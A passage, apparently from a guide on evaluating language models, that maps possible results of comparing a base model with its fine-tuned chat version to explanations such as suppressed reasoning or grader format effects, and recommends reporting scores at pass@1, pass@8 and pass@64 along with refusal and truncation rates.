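|---|---|
| The chat model does worse on the bare question but catches up when its response opens with reasoning | It has lost the habit of reasoning first |
| It does worse with every prompt but recovers after the brief retraining | Fine-tuning suppressed the ability |
| It does not recover | Fine-tuning may have erased the ability, though other prompts or longer training might still restore it |
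| The versions are level at pass@1, but the base model leads at pass@64 | The chat model's answers have become less varied |
| The gap depends on the grader | The test is measuring answer format |

The tester should publish the scores for every prompt, including the poor ones, at pass@1, pass@8 and pass@64. It also helps to report, for each version, the share of answers that had no final number, ran out of tokens, were refusals or contained no written reasoning. Without those figures, a reader can't tell a model that reasons badly from one that stopped too soon.

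An outside evaluator with only API access can still run the prompting, sampling and grading stages on the chat model, as far as the API allows. If the score were low, the evaluator wouldn't know why until the developer ran the same problems on the base model.
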